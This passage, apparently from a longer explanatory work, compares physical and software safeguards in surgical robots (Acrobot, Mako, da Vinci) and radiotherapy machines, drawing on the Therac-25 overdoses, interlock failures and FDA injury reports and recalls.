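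The Acrobot's motors can push with at most about 80 newtons at the tip. In this example the spring reaches that limit at 4 millimetres, and beyond that the resistance stops growing. A surgeon who pushes on the handle with 100 newtons will therefore cross the boundary.

Stronger motors would make the Acrobot's boundary firmer, but they would also let a bad command push the cutter harder. A cobot largely avoids this trade-off because a wheel that can't roll sideways provides the resistance at its boundary.

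The Imperial team's next machine, the Signature Robot, resists less firmly. Souipas and colleagues report that it weighs less than 2 kilograms and can resist with up to 25 newtons, so the 50-newton push would overpower it. But the surgeon holds its cutter between the fingers, with the wrist on a support, and should normally push with much less force than that.

Errors in locating the boundary add to the spring's give. Souipas and colleagues measured an average positioning error of 0.82 millimetres in the Signature Robot itself. If a robot with that error also has a registration error of 1 millimetre, and both are in the same direction as the surgeon's push, the 2.5 millimetres become about 4.3. The surgeon feels the same firm resistance wherever the boundary is, and so cannot tell from the handle that the boundary is in the wrong place.

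### The randomised trial of the Acrobot

Justin Cobb, an orthopaedic surgeon at Imperial, led a randomised trial of the robot, and the team published the results in 2006. The patients had partial knee replacements, which replace the joint surface on only one side of the knee. The Engineer's *Robot knee surgery more accurate* reports 14 patients in the conventional group and 13 in the robot group. The conventional group had 15 knees, since one patient had both done.

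The main measure was the angle between the thigh bone and the shin bone on a CT scan after surgery. Imperial College London's *Acrobot* reports that all 13 knees in the robot group were within 2 degrees of the planned angle, compared with 6 of 15 (40%) in the conventional group. If the robot had made no difference, the chance of all nine knees outside that range being in the conventional group would have been less than one in a thousand.

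The operations took longer with the robot, and the team noted no adverse effects. The result is good evidence that the registration was accurate enough and that the boundary held in those 13 knees. The robot group was even smaller than the Probot's, though, which is too small to show much about injuries.

The Acrobot company changed owners in 2010, and in 2013 the American firm Mako Surgical bought its technology. Stryker, a large implant maker, agreed to buy Mako later that year for $1.65 billion. Mako already had its own robot, which it had used on patients since 2006.

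### Mako: a boundary that follows the bone

Mako's robot is now the most widely used orthopaedic robot for joint surgery, according to *Effectiveness of Periarticular Pin Tracker Placement Through a Single Main Incision*. The surgeon guides a saw or rotary cutter on the end of a robot arm, and the arm's motors resist movement past the edge of the planned cut. Moses, Quaid and Kang (2015) write in *Method and Apparatus for Controlling a Haptic Device*, one of the company's patents, that the surgeon may feel as if the tool has hit a wall. The robot's US clearance for total knee replacement, reproduced by Innolitics, calls these limits "software defined spatial boundaries".

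The patent criticises the Acrobot for needing a rigidly clamped leg. Surgeons using Mako instead screw pins into the thigh bone and shin bone and attach reflective markers, which a camera follows. When the leg moves, the software moves the boundary with it. The software can restrict the arm or the tool if the camera loses sight of the markers, or if the tool goes too far past the boundary.

The surgeon still has to register the bones first, touching a probe to 40 points on each so that the software can match them to the CT scan (Dretakis and Koutserimpas, 2024, *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty*). The surgeon has to touch lightly because diseased cartilage can be soft, and a probe that sinks into it records a point that is too deep. Worn or missing cartilage can also spoil the match.

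A tracker that has shifted is in some ways worse than one the camera can't see. The camera measures the markers, not the bone, so if the markers twist on their pins but stay in view, the software moves the boundary as though the bone had moved. A twist of 1 degree moves the boundary by about 1.7 millimetres at 10 centimetres from the pins, and by more at the joint, since the recommended place for the thigh pins is more than 10 centimetres above the kneecap.

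The safeguard is a separate small checkpoint fixed in each bone. The surgeon touches it with the probe, and the software compares the measured position with the expected one. Dretakis and Koutserimpas advise repeating this check before each use of the saw. If a tracker comes loose before any cutting, the surgeon can reattach it and repeat the registration. After the first cuts this is much harder, and the remaining cuts may be less accurate.

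The system recognises only bone, not soft tissue, so a saw can injure a ligament that lies across its path without crossing the boundary. Dretakis and Koutserimpas warn that it is up to the surgeon to prevent damage to the tendon below the kneecap and the ligaments at the sides of the knee. They recommend watching the knee as well as the screen.

### Injuries in practice

There is fairly good evidence that these robots place implants accurately. In a single-centre trial, surgeons randomly assigned 139 patients to a partial knee replacement with a robot arm or with ordinary cutting guides. *Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* (2017) reports that the robot group did significantly better on implant accuracy and walking.

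The benefit to patients is less clear for total knee replacement. *Robotic vs. conventional total knee arthroplasty over two decades*, a review of randomised trials, found that robots did not give significantly better clinical results in patients who mostly had mildly bowed legs. It did find less damage to bone and soft tissue around the joint, and less pain in the first week. This fits with a boundary around the bone, since a saw that can't overshoot the bone is less likely to reach the tissue behind it. The review also mentions serious complications in early case series, when surgeons were still learning to use the robots. Mako's total knee version dates only from 2017, so some of those cases probably involved other robots.

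The evidence for that version's first US clearance was thin. Innolitics lists a non-randomised study of 89 patients at three sites, with three months of follow-up. The company compared the patients' complication rates with published rates for ordinary surgery.

Later studies mostly find similar complication rates with and without a robot, but they provide little evidence about rare injuries. *Platform‐Specific Learning Curves in Robotic‐Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review covering several makes of robot, found complication data in 25 studies, only six of which had a comparison group. Four of those six found no significant difference. One of the others reported no complications with the robot and 14 without it, while another recorded 14 repeat operations with the robot and 11 without it.

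The pins can cause infection, damage nerves or blood vessels, and weaken the bone until it breaks. *Effectiveness of Periarticular Pin Tracker Placement Through a Single Main Incision* cites a study of 7,336 cases in which 1.4% of patients had a pin-related complication. The rate ranged from 0.3% to 8%. *Robotic-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty*, another 2026 review, describes such events as relatively rare and often outweighed by the benefits. That may well be right, but a surgeon using ordinary cutting guides doesn't need tracker pins. The robot's software needs them because it can't enforce a programmed boundary without locating the bone.

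### Weak motors and the surgeon's grip

A Mako or Acrobot boundary feels solid to a surgeon pushing against it, but the force comes from motors following a program. *Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures* (Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena, 2014), a survey of the method, defines such boundaries as "high-level control algorithms". They are therefore written rules, related to the safety filters that check the movements of autonomous robots. Like the outline in the Probot's program, they don't count as physical incapacity under the worst-command test.

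These robots have protections besides the program. The Acrobot's motors are weak by design, and its joints move easily by hand when the power is off. The surgeon also holds the tool and can pull it back.

The Acrobot's motors are physically unable to push with more than about 80 newtons, roughly the weight of 8 kilograms, whatever command they receive. A surgeon who is braced for it can resist that force. The limit prevents crushing injuries and violent swings of the arm, but it does little to prevent cuts, because a spinning cutter needs far less force to go through soft tissue.

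The surgeon's grip is harder to classify because it works whatever the software commands, as a physical limit does, but depends on the surgeon being ready. Suppose the moving parts have a mass of 4 kilograms and the motors suddenly push with the full 80 newtons while the surgeon's hand is relaxed. The cutter accelerates at 20 metres per second squared and travels 25 millimetres in a twentieth of a second, before anybody could react. A firm grip would reduce this distance considerably. The surgeon has time to respond to a slow drift, provided it is noticeable.

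Weak motors and a good grip don't protect against a boundary set in the wrong place, because the surgeon is pushing the cutter willingly and trusts the robot to resist at the right point.

### Boundaries for tissue that moves

Programmed boundaries work well on bone because it keeps its shape. Imperial College London's *Active constraints for robot-assisted neurosurgery* points out that this rigidity is unusual. Most soft tissue shifts and deforms when the surgeon touches it, so a boundary fixed in advance soon stops matching the anatomy, even if the registration was perfect.

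Cameras can keep the boundary up to date. Morad and colleagues describe a laser surgery system, by Olivieri and others, that uses a pair of cameras to build a three-dimensional picture of the tissue. The system then applies an artificial force to the surgeon's hand, so the surgeon can feel the surface although the laser never touches it.

In *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*, Souipas, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to locate surgical instruments in images from a single ordinary camera and set boundaries from their positions. They tested both a region the robot had to stay out of and one it had to stay inside. Instruments are easier to locate than tissue because they are rigid and have known shapes. For the Signature Robot, the Imperial team planned two camera systems, one to avoid collisions with instruments and the other to locate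 the patient's anatomy without pins and follow soft tissue.

A boundary set by camera is still a written rule, but its position depends on how well a trained network interprets the picture. Blood or a gloved hand can block the view. The boundary also lags behind moving tissue. If the tissue moves at 10 millimetres per second and the system takes a tenth of a second to process each picture, the boundary is 1 millimetre behind.

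A moving boundary can push the tool even when the surgeon is holding it still. If an error by the network in one frame moves the boundary 3 millimetres past the cutter, a spring stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre produces a sudden push of 60 newtons. Souipas, Laws and colleagues planned to try boundaries that act like friction instead of a spring. Friction only resists movement, so a jump in the boundary would make the cutter harder to move but would not push it.

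## The Therac-25: replacing hardware interlocks with software

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine, not a robot arm, but it allows an unusually direct comparison between physical and software safeguards because an earlier model ran some of the same code with hardware interlocks. AECL, a Canadian state-owned company, sold the Therac-25 from late 1982, and clinics installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

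### One machine with two beams

A medical linear accelerator fires electrons, which by themselves treat only fairly shallow tumours. To reach deeper ones, the machine fires the electrons at a target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays, so a hospital didn't need two machines.

A turntable in the machine's head moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. Electron treatment used magnets that swept the narrow beam across the treatment area. X-ray treatment used the target and a cone-shaped filter that made the X-ray beam even. In a third position, a mirror and a lamp helped the operator aim the machine, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

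X-ray treatment needs about 100 times as much electron current as electron treatment, because so much of the energy is lost in the target and the filter. If the machine fires at the X-ray current with the target out of the beam's path, the electrons hit the patient directly.

AECL couldn't remove this hazard by fitting a weaker electron gun, because the machine would then have produced too few X-rays to be useful. An accelerator that treated only with electrons could have used a weak gun and been inherently safe in this respect. In a machine with both beams, something has to prevent the high current from coming on when the target is missing. Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks did this in the earlier Therac-20. In the Therac-25, AECL gave much of the job to the computer and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware.

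The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

### The six overdoses

The gray is the unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 2 grays. The estimates for the six patients are rough, because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses.

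| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (grays) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 150 to 200, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 130 to 170 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 165 to 250 | Paralysis; died after five months |
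| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 250 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 80 to 100 | Died in April |

Leveson and Turner attribute three deaths to the overdoses: those of the two Tyler patients and the second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer.

The operators had little chance of noticing an overdose. The raw beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so their readings were far too low. At Tyler in March, the screen showed 6 units of dose when the operator had asked for 202. It also showed the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the patient received a second dose as he was getting up to find help. Pressing "P" was the normal response because the machine stopped so often. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

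That day the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. If both had been working, the operator might have prevented the second dose but not the first, which took less than a second.

### An edit that the software missed

Most patients at Tyler had X-ray treatment, and in both accidents the operator typed "x" out of habit when she wanted "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen. The fault lay in how the software handled that correction:

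1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the software took the entry as complete. It loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting the magnets that steer the beam inside the machine, which took about 8 seconds.
2. During those 8 seconds it was supposed to watch for edits. But it did so only while a certain flag was set, and a timing routine cleared the flag after the first of several magnets. The software then ignored any edit made while it was adjusting the others.
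3. A separate part of the program did read the corrected letter, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The beam settings were still those for X-rays, and the software had no check that compared them with the position of the turntable.

The screen displayed "beam ready", and the machine fired the beam at the current used for X-rays with no target in place. The fault could occur only if the operator finished the correction within 8 seconds.

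Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. As a first remedy, AECL had hospitals remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter to hospitals described neither the defect nor the danger.

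### A counter that returned to zero

The second overdose at Yakima had a different cause. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the aim, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it back for treatment.

While the machine was getting ready, a setup routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a variable on each pass. Another part of the program checked the position of the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 brought it back to 0. The program therefore skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass.

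The operator gave the command at exactly that moment, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror instead of the target in its path.

Ordinary testing is bad at finding a fault like this. If testers give the command at random moments, about one attempt in 256 will trigger the fault, so a team that tries 100 times has a 68% chance of missing it. Once AECL knew where to look, it fixed the fault easily by making the routine set the variable to a fixed number instead of adding to it.

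By then the FDA doubted that repairing faults one at a time would ever make the machine safe. In February 1987 one of its directors wrote that it was impossible for the agency to find all the ways the software could fail. Leveson and Turner likewise concluded that "there will always be another bug" in complex software in general.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, heard about the deaths in Tyler and wondered whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same fault. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and later the trouble would disappear for months. Borger linked the blown fuses to certain ways of editing the settings and traced them to the fault that had caused the Tyler deaths.

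On the Therac-20, the editing fault was only a nuisance, because protective circuits independent of the computer monitored the beam and kept it from turning on. This is close to a controlled experiment, since the two machines had the same error but very different hardware around it. There is no similar evidence about the counter.

The interlocks also hid the error so well that nobody investigated it, and AECL's engineers borrowed Therac-20 routines for the Therac-25. ROBODOC's designers had rejected a second air valve over much the same concern, that a backup could hide a fault.

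The FDA told AECL in February 1987 that the turntable needed a hardware interlock, and that clinics should stop routine treatment until the company corrected the machine. The final plan included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. It also added a sensor that showed operators the exact position of the turntable. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before any of the three fatal overdoses.

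An independent turntable check could have stopped the Yakima overdose in 1987, but probably not the ones at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position shown on the screen but the current was wrong. The clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock to check the current from the electron gun, but AECL called the interlock redundant.

### When the interlock is broken

Hardware interlocks fail too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004) traces one such case in Poland to two broken parts. The accelerator was a Polish version of the French Neptune, on which AECL and its French partner had based the Therac-6, the first Therac machine.

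In February 2001 a power cut shut the machine down during a treatment. After the restart, a blown fuse left both of the chambers that measure the beam without power. The control circuit raised the current whenever the measured dose rate was too low, so it drove the electron gun to its limit, which was set high. An interlock should have prevented the machine from starting, but the fault signal had to pass through a diode that had also broken, so the panel showed a green light.

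Physicists later measured an output 37 times the normal rate for the beam in use. All five patients needed surgery, and bone samples from three of them indicated doses of 60 to 80 grays, when their doctors had prescribed 2 to 2.5.

The interlock at Białystok needed a signal to stop the beam. If it had needed a signal to allow the beam, the same broken diode would have shut the machine down. Regular testing is the other defence. If an interlock breaks down at an average rate *λ* and staff test it at intervals of *T*, the fraction of time for which it is broken without anyone knowing is roughly

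$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

An interlock that fails once every ten years on average, and that staff test once a year, is out of action about 5% of the time. Daily testing reduces this to about 0.014%. A steel stop like the Probot's is less prone to undetected failure, because it doesn't depend on a signal and anyone can see whether it is there.

People can also bypass or misread working hardware. In Hanoi in 1992, somebody entered an irradiation room without the operators' knowledge and lost a hand, an accident the IAEA uses to show what happens when safety systems or procedures are ignored or bypassed. In Spain in 1990, according to the IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction*, a technician's faulty repair left an accelerator running at maximum energy whatever the operator selected. An instrument on the control panel correctly showed the maximum,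 but staff assumed the needle was stuck and treated 27 patients in ten days. The fault was in a transistor and its repair, not in software. Fifteen patients died from the overexposure, compared with the three deaths Leveson and Turner attribute to the Therac-25.

### More than one cause

Leveson and Turner say that blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a software error is nearly useless, because the only remedies would then be perfect software or no software. They also blame AECL's failure to follow up on accident reports. After the first accident at Tyler, AECL staff told Hager they knew of no other overexposures, although the company had investigated one at Hamilton months before. It had blamed that overdose on a faulty switch, though it couldn't reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima later cited that claim as one reason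 they hadn't suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns.

A better-managed company might have caught the problem after the first or second patient, but Leveson and Turner still advise engineers to keep the standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. An interlock can protect patients while managers are wrong about the cause of a problem, as AECL's were for months.

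Many engineers have not followed the advice. Leveson's retrospective *The Therac-25* (2017) found that software was still often replacing hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear power plants. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them. Such a backup fails the worst-command test, as does a two-button press wired through a program.

### Intruders

The Therac-25's faults occurred only with unlucky timing, but an attacker can trigger such faults deliberately. In 2015 researchers took over a surgical robot used for research through its network link, which shows that limits enforced only by software are as vulnerable to attack as the software itself. An intruder who can rewrite the control program can also remove the limits programmed into it. The intruder cannot override a circuit that cuts the power when the current is too high, provided that no program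 can change the circuit's threshold.

### What the standards require

The main standard for treatment accelerators, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), now requires independent protection. As the IAEA's Białystok report summarises the 1998 edition, any machine that could deliver more than ten times its specified maximum dose rate because of a fault must have a monitor on a separate circuit that keeps the excess dose below 4 grays, about two ordinary treatments. No single fault may create a hazard, and staff must be able to test the protection before or between irradiations. The later edition, IEC (2009), keeps the principle that an interlock stops the machine once its performance drifts past set limits.

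Under IEC 62304, the general standard for medical software, independent hardware can reduce the design and testing work that the software requires. The standard sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, and the higher classes require more of this work. MathWorks' *IEC 62304* explains that the class depends on the worst situation that could follow a malfunction after protections outside the software are taken into account. Hardware that prevents harm even when the software fails can therefore lower the class, according to MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle*. When assigning a class, manufacturers have to assume that the probability of software failure is 1, an assumption much closer to the worst-command test than AECL's figure of one in 100 billion.

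This rule gives companies a good reason to fit interlocks, but software in a lower class gets less scrutiny. If the interlock then breaks unnoticed, as at Białystok, the patient depends on the less thoroughly checked program. The rule is still sensible if somebody tests the interlock often enough. It is also likely to last for some time. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, the version amended in 2015 is still current, and its replacement may not appear until 2029.

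The central requirement of the surgical robot standard that Chinzei describes is that a loss of performance in the robot's motion control must not create an unacceptable risk. This requirement specifies a result, and how a manufacturer achieves it depends on the robot. In keyhole surgery, for example, the robot must stop quickly when an operator commands it to.

Interlocks are harder to design for a surgical robot than for an accelerator. The accelerator's dangerous state is a high current with no target in place, which a current sensor and a switch can detect. A robot's dangerous state may be a blade 5 millimetres from where it should be, moving at normal speed and with normal force. An independent circuit can cut the power if a joint moves too fast or a motor draws too much current, but it cannot distinguish an artery from the tissue the surgeon means to cut.

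## The da Vinci system: injuries from a robot that makes no surgical decisions

The da Vinci only copies the movements of a surgeon at a console, but patients still get hurt. Surgeons have used the robot in millions of operations since 2000, so its injury records are far larger than those available for the Probot or the Acrobot.

### From the surgeon's hands to the instruments

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) describes the robot's three main parts: the console, a cart for the video equipment, and a patient cart with four arms. One arm holds a camera and the others hold up to three instruments. Sensors measure how the surgeon moves the hand controls, a computer works out the matching movement, and motors in the arms carry it out. Because no rod or cable connects the surgeon's hands to the instruments, every movement passes through software, even though the software has no surgical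 plan.

The software also scales down the surgeon's movements, so that the instrument moves less than the hand. In a laboratory test reported in *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* (Servais, Rashidi and colleagues, 2024), the "fine" setting had a ratio of 7 to 1, so a hand movement of 14 millimetres moved the tip by 2. The software also filters out tremor, which it can do because a hand shakes much faster than it moves on purpose. Scaling and filtering are both rules written in software, and a faulty program could command the same motors to move the instrument the full 14 millimetres.

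Each instrument ends in a small jointed wrist, which thin cables bend and turn. The wrist lets the surgeon work at angles that a straight keyhole instrument can't reach. It also adds to the places where a bad command could send a blade, rather than acting as a safeguard.

### The fixed pivot at the incision

The instruments enter the body through narrow tubes in small incisions. If an ordinary robot arm swung an instrument sideways, the shaft would press against the edge of the incision and could tear the abdominal wall. The da Vinci's arms prevent this with a linkage that only lets the instrument tilt around and slide through one fixed point, which staff line up with the abdominal wall. The curved bow on the Probot's frame worked in a similar way.

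The pivot is a physical limit because the linkage creates it. Some other surgical robots have arms that could move the instrument anywhere. Their pivot is a rule written in software, which calculates the point and keeps the instrument to it.

The linkage protects the abdominal wall only if staff put the pivot in the right place. If it sits a distance *h* above or below the wall, tilting the instrument by an angle *θ* drags the shaft sideways at the wall by

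$$x = h\tan\theta$$

With the pivot 20 millimetres out of place, a tilt of 30 degrees drags the shaft about 12 millimetres.

The pivot also does very little to confine the tip. If an instrument can reach 200 millimetres past the pivot and tilt by 45 degrees in any direction, the formula used for the Probot shows that it can reach about 5 litres of the patient's body, compared with 31 millilitres for the prostate frame. A surgeon who operates all over the abdomen needs that space, but it contains a lot of tissue that the surgeon does not intend to cut.

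| Safeguard | How it works | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot at the incision | A linkage in the arm | Physical limit |
| Motion scaling | Software shrinks hand movements | Written rule |
| Tremor filtering | Software removes rapid shaking | Written rule |
| Fault detection | Software halts the robot when it detects an error | Written rule |
| Head sensor | Instruments stop when the surgeon's head leaves the viewer | Interlock; depends on the wiring |
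| Emergency stop | A button locks the arms | Interlock; depends on the wiring |
| Insulation on instruments | A coating keeps electric current inside the shaft | Physical, but it wears out |

The da Vinci does poorly on the worst-command test because faulty software could move a blade or a live electrode anywhere within a 5-litre volume.

### Fourteen years of injury reports

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) covers 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 on robots for keyhole surgery, mostly the da Vinci. The team wrote a program to find the reports in the FDA's public database of medical device problems and checked the results by hand. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions that the reporters had not classed as injuries or deaths.

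These were the main technical problems:

| Problem | Reports | Share of all reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 1 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 0 |

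Some reports appear in more than one row. Nearly half of all reports described other faults, such as damaged cables.

When a piece of an instrument broke off, the surgical team usually had to interrupt the operation to find it. Arcing, in which current jumps from the instrument to nearby tissue, was reported less often but caused more injuries.

Unintended operation is the category closest to a bad command. It includes instruments that moved without the surgeon's input or switched themselves on, but also instruments that jammed or that the robot failed to recognise, so not every case involved a robot moving by itself. Such movement can injure people. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) lists a US lawsuit, settled for $700,000, over a gallbladder operation in which an arm moved spontaneously and the patient's liver was torn.

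System errors mostly come from the robot's own fault detection, which stops the machine when it can't correct a problem. In 62% of these reports, the surgeon had to finish without the robot. Stopping is usually the right response, but it can cause harm. In one chest operation that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, an electronic part failed and the robot shut down with an error that nobody could clear. The surgeon continued, moving the camera by hand. The operation ran very long, the gas that kept the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured.

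The program identified a technical problem in only five of the 144 death reports. The team also read 86 death reports from before 2013. The people who filed them attributed half of the deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by surgeons or staff, and gave no cause for nearly a third. Fifteen patients died during the operation itself, five of them from accidental cuts or punctures, which can happen even when the robot is working perfectly because it copies the surgeon's mistakes.

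Malfunctions were involved in 62% of the 410 injury reports from before 2013 that the team read, but in only 32% of injury reports over the whole period. Much of the difference probably comes from 2013, when about two-thirds of all the injury reports arrived, after the FDA and the press had raised concerns about robotic surgery.

### The number of operations

Surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations during those 14 years, with roughly one reported death per 12,000 operations. From 2007 on, the combined rate of injuries and deaths was fairly steady at 83 per 100,000 operations, or one in 1,200.

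These figures are lower bounds. About 2% of the reports were voluntary. The rest came from manufacturers and distributors, which must report by law but can report only what they hear about. Hospitals that published their own records found malfunctions in about 3% of operations, more than six times the rate in the FDA's database. Alemzadeh and colleagues add that a surgeon's mistake is less likely to be reported there than a broken device.

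A report can show that a particular failure is possible, and often how it happened, but not whether the same patient would have done better without the robot. Counts of reports are also a poor guide to trends. The rate of all reports rose from an average of 550 per 100,000 operations in earlier years to about 1,000 in 2013, but Intuitive had recently changed how it reported broken cables.

Comparing robotic with ordinary surgery requires studies that follow both groups of patients. Keenan and colleagues cite complication rates for prostate removal of 7.8% with a robot, 11.1% with ordinary keyhole surgery and 17.9% with open surgery. Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. Still, a robot can leave patients better off on average even if it causes new kinds of injury.

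Between 2007 and 2013, reported deaths were about nine times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery (52 against 6 per 100,000 operations). Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the operations in the first group are more complex and that surgeons had less practice doing them with a robot.

A more recent and larger analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), found 66,651 reports for an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations between January 2015 and June 2025. The reports included 55 injuries and 3 deaths per 100,000 operations, a combined rate about 30% below the earlier one. The robots may have become safer or surgeons more practised, but a change in reporting could also explain the drop.

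Hsieh and Huang also found that the da Vinci SP, which passes all its instruments through one incision, had a reported injury rate 30 times that of the standard X and Xi models. A gap that large deserves investigation, although surgeons may use the SP for different operations or report its problems more often. Hsieh and Huang recommend a registry that follows patients from the start.

Malfunctions probably cause only a minority of the injuries. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025) pooled earlier studies in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* and estimated that malfunctions caused injuries in 0.01% of operations.

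### Recent recalls

Several recent recalls involved safeguards that failed or did not cover the problem. One concerned the screw that slides an instrument in and out of the patient, which can bend and later break. Intuitive had introduced a test for bent screws after failures that led to a field action in 2022. According to the FDA, a software error kept the test from alerting technicians to the result, so arms that had failed it stayed in use. In November 2025 the company told hospitals to stop using the affected robots. The broken interlock at Białystok similarly left staff with no warning that anything was wrong.

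Another recall, in December 2025, covered 47 consoles of the newest model, the da Vinci 5. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) explains that outdated software in the viewer could make both displays go blank while the instruments stayed active. The robot would not stop by itself, because the interlock checks whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer, not whether the displays show a picture. Intuitive told surgeons to stop the instruments by taking their head out of the viewer. An assistant watching a separate screen could then move the instruments somewhere safe.

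The most serious recall concerned a stapler attachment that closes a blood vessel with rows of staples and cuts it. With one type of cartridge, the robot sometimes signalled that it had finished when the staple line was incomplete, leaving the cut vessel open. The patient could then bleed to death even if the arm was in the right place and moving gently. FDA's *Surgical Stapler Reload Recall* reports four serious injuries and one death by February 2026. Intuitive was still looking for the cause when it spoke to MedTech Dive in March.

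### Burns from worn insulation

Many da Vinci instruments cut tissue or seal blood vessels with electric current. In the monopolar kind, the current leaves the tip of the instrument, passes through the patient's body and returns through a large pad on the skin. The same current burns tissue at the tip but not under the pad, because at the tip it passes through a much smaller area. The heat released in each cubic millimetre of tissue is proportional to

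$$q = \rho\left(\frac{I}{A}\right)^2$$

where *I* is the current, *A* the area it passes through and *ρ* the electrical resistivity of the tissue. If a crack in the shaft's insulation has an area of 1 square millimetre and the pad has 100 square centimetres, the area at the crack is 10,000 times smaller. If all the current escaped there, the heating would be 100 million times as intense as under the pad.

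A tiny crack can be worse than an obvious one because it concentrates the current more. The surgeon may also miss it, since the camera usually points at the tip of the instrument and the crack may be further up the shaft. The surgeon then has no reason to look for a burn until the patient falls ill.

Some danger remains even when the insulation is intact. *Complications of electrosurgery* describes how a live instrument can pass its current to another metal instrument by touching it, or induce a weaker current in nearby metal or tissue through the insulation.

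Electrical insulation is passive protection, like Kletz's fire insulation, and it wears out. Passing an instrument through the entry tubes, sterilising it and using high voltages can all damage the coating. *Factors affecting insulation failure in reusable surgical devices* gives rates of failed insulation in robotic instruments from 2.6% to 81.7%, too wide a range to give a typical figure. The high end is close to an older result, cited in *Advances and safe use of energy devices in lung cancer surgery*, that 81.6% of robotic forceps had failed insulation after their tenth use. The first paper found no significant link between failures and the number of cleanings, so retiring instruments earlier may not help. It recommends regular checks with a detector, which few hospitals carry out.

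Burns have also led to lawsuits. Sandra Sultzer had robotic surgery for colon cancer in September 2021 and died the following February. According to NBC Chicago, her husband's lawsuit alleged that the robot burned and tore her small intestine, and that Intuitive knew the robot's insulation could leak current. He filed it in Florida in February 2024 and agreed to drop it that July, according to Law360's *Sultzer v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, so the case didn't establish what caused her death.

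Intuitive faces injury lawsuits, and says in its report for the quarter to June 2026 that it "disputes these allegations" and is defending itself. Relias Media's *Important Lessons for Medical Providers from Case Against Surgical Device Manufacturer* describes a case over a monopolar instrument in which the judge dismissed a claim that the company had failed to warn doctors, but allowed a claim about a manufacturing defect to continue. Keenan and colleagues reviewed 61 malpractice cases from the United States and found that most of the claims blamed human error, not the device.

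Designers can make stray burns less likely, though still possible, by using bipolar instruments, in which the current passes between two jaws instead of through the rest of the patient's body. They can't make the current too weak to burn, because surgeons use it to burn tissue.

### Force feedback on the da Vinci 5

On earlier models, surgeons could not feel how hard the instruments were pushing. They learned to judge the force by watching the tissue stretch, which works less well when the instrument is holding still. The da Vinci 5, which Intuitive launched in the United States in 2024, has optional instruments with force sensors at the tip. The sensors measure pushing and pulling in three directions, and motors in the surgeon's hand controls reproduce the force. The surgeon can choose low, medium or high sensitivity, or switch the feedback off.

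Force feedback lets the surgeon feel resistance, but not texture or how hard the jaws are gripping. Servais and colleagues put the smallest force that users can typically detect at 0.5 newtons. The feedback does not restrict the surgeon, who can feel resistance and still push through it.

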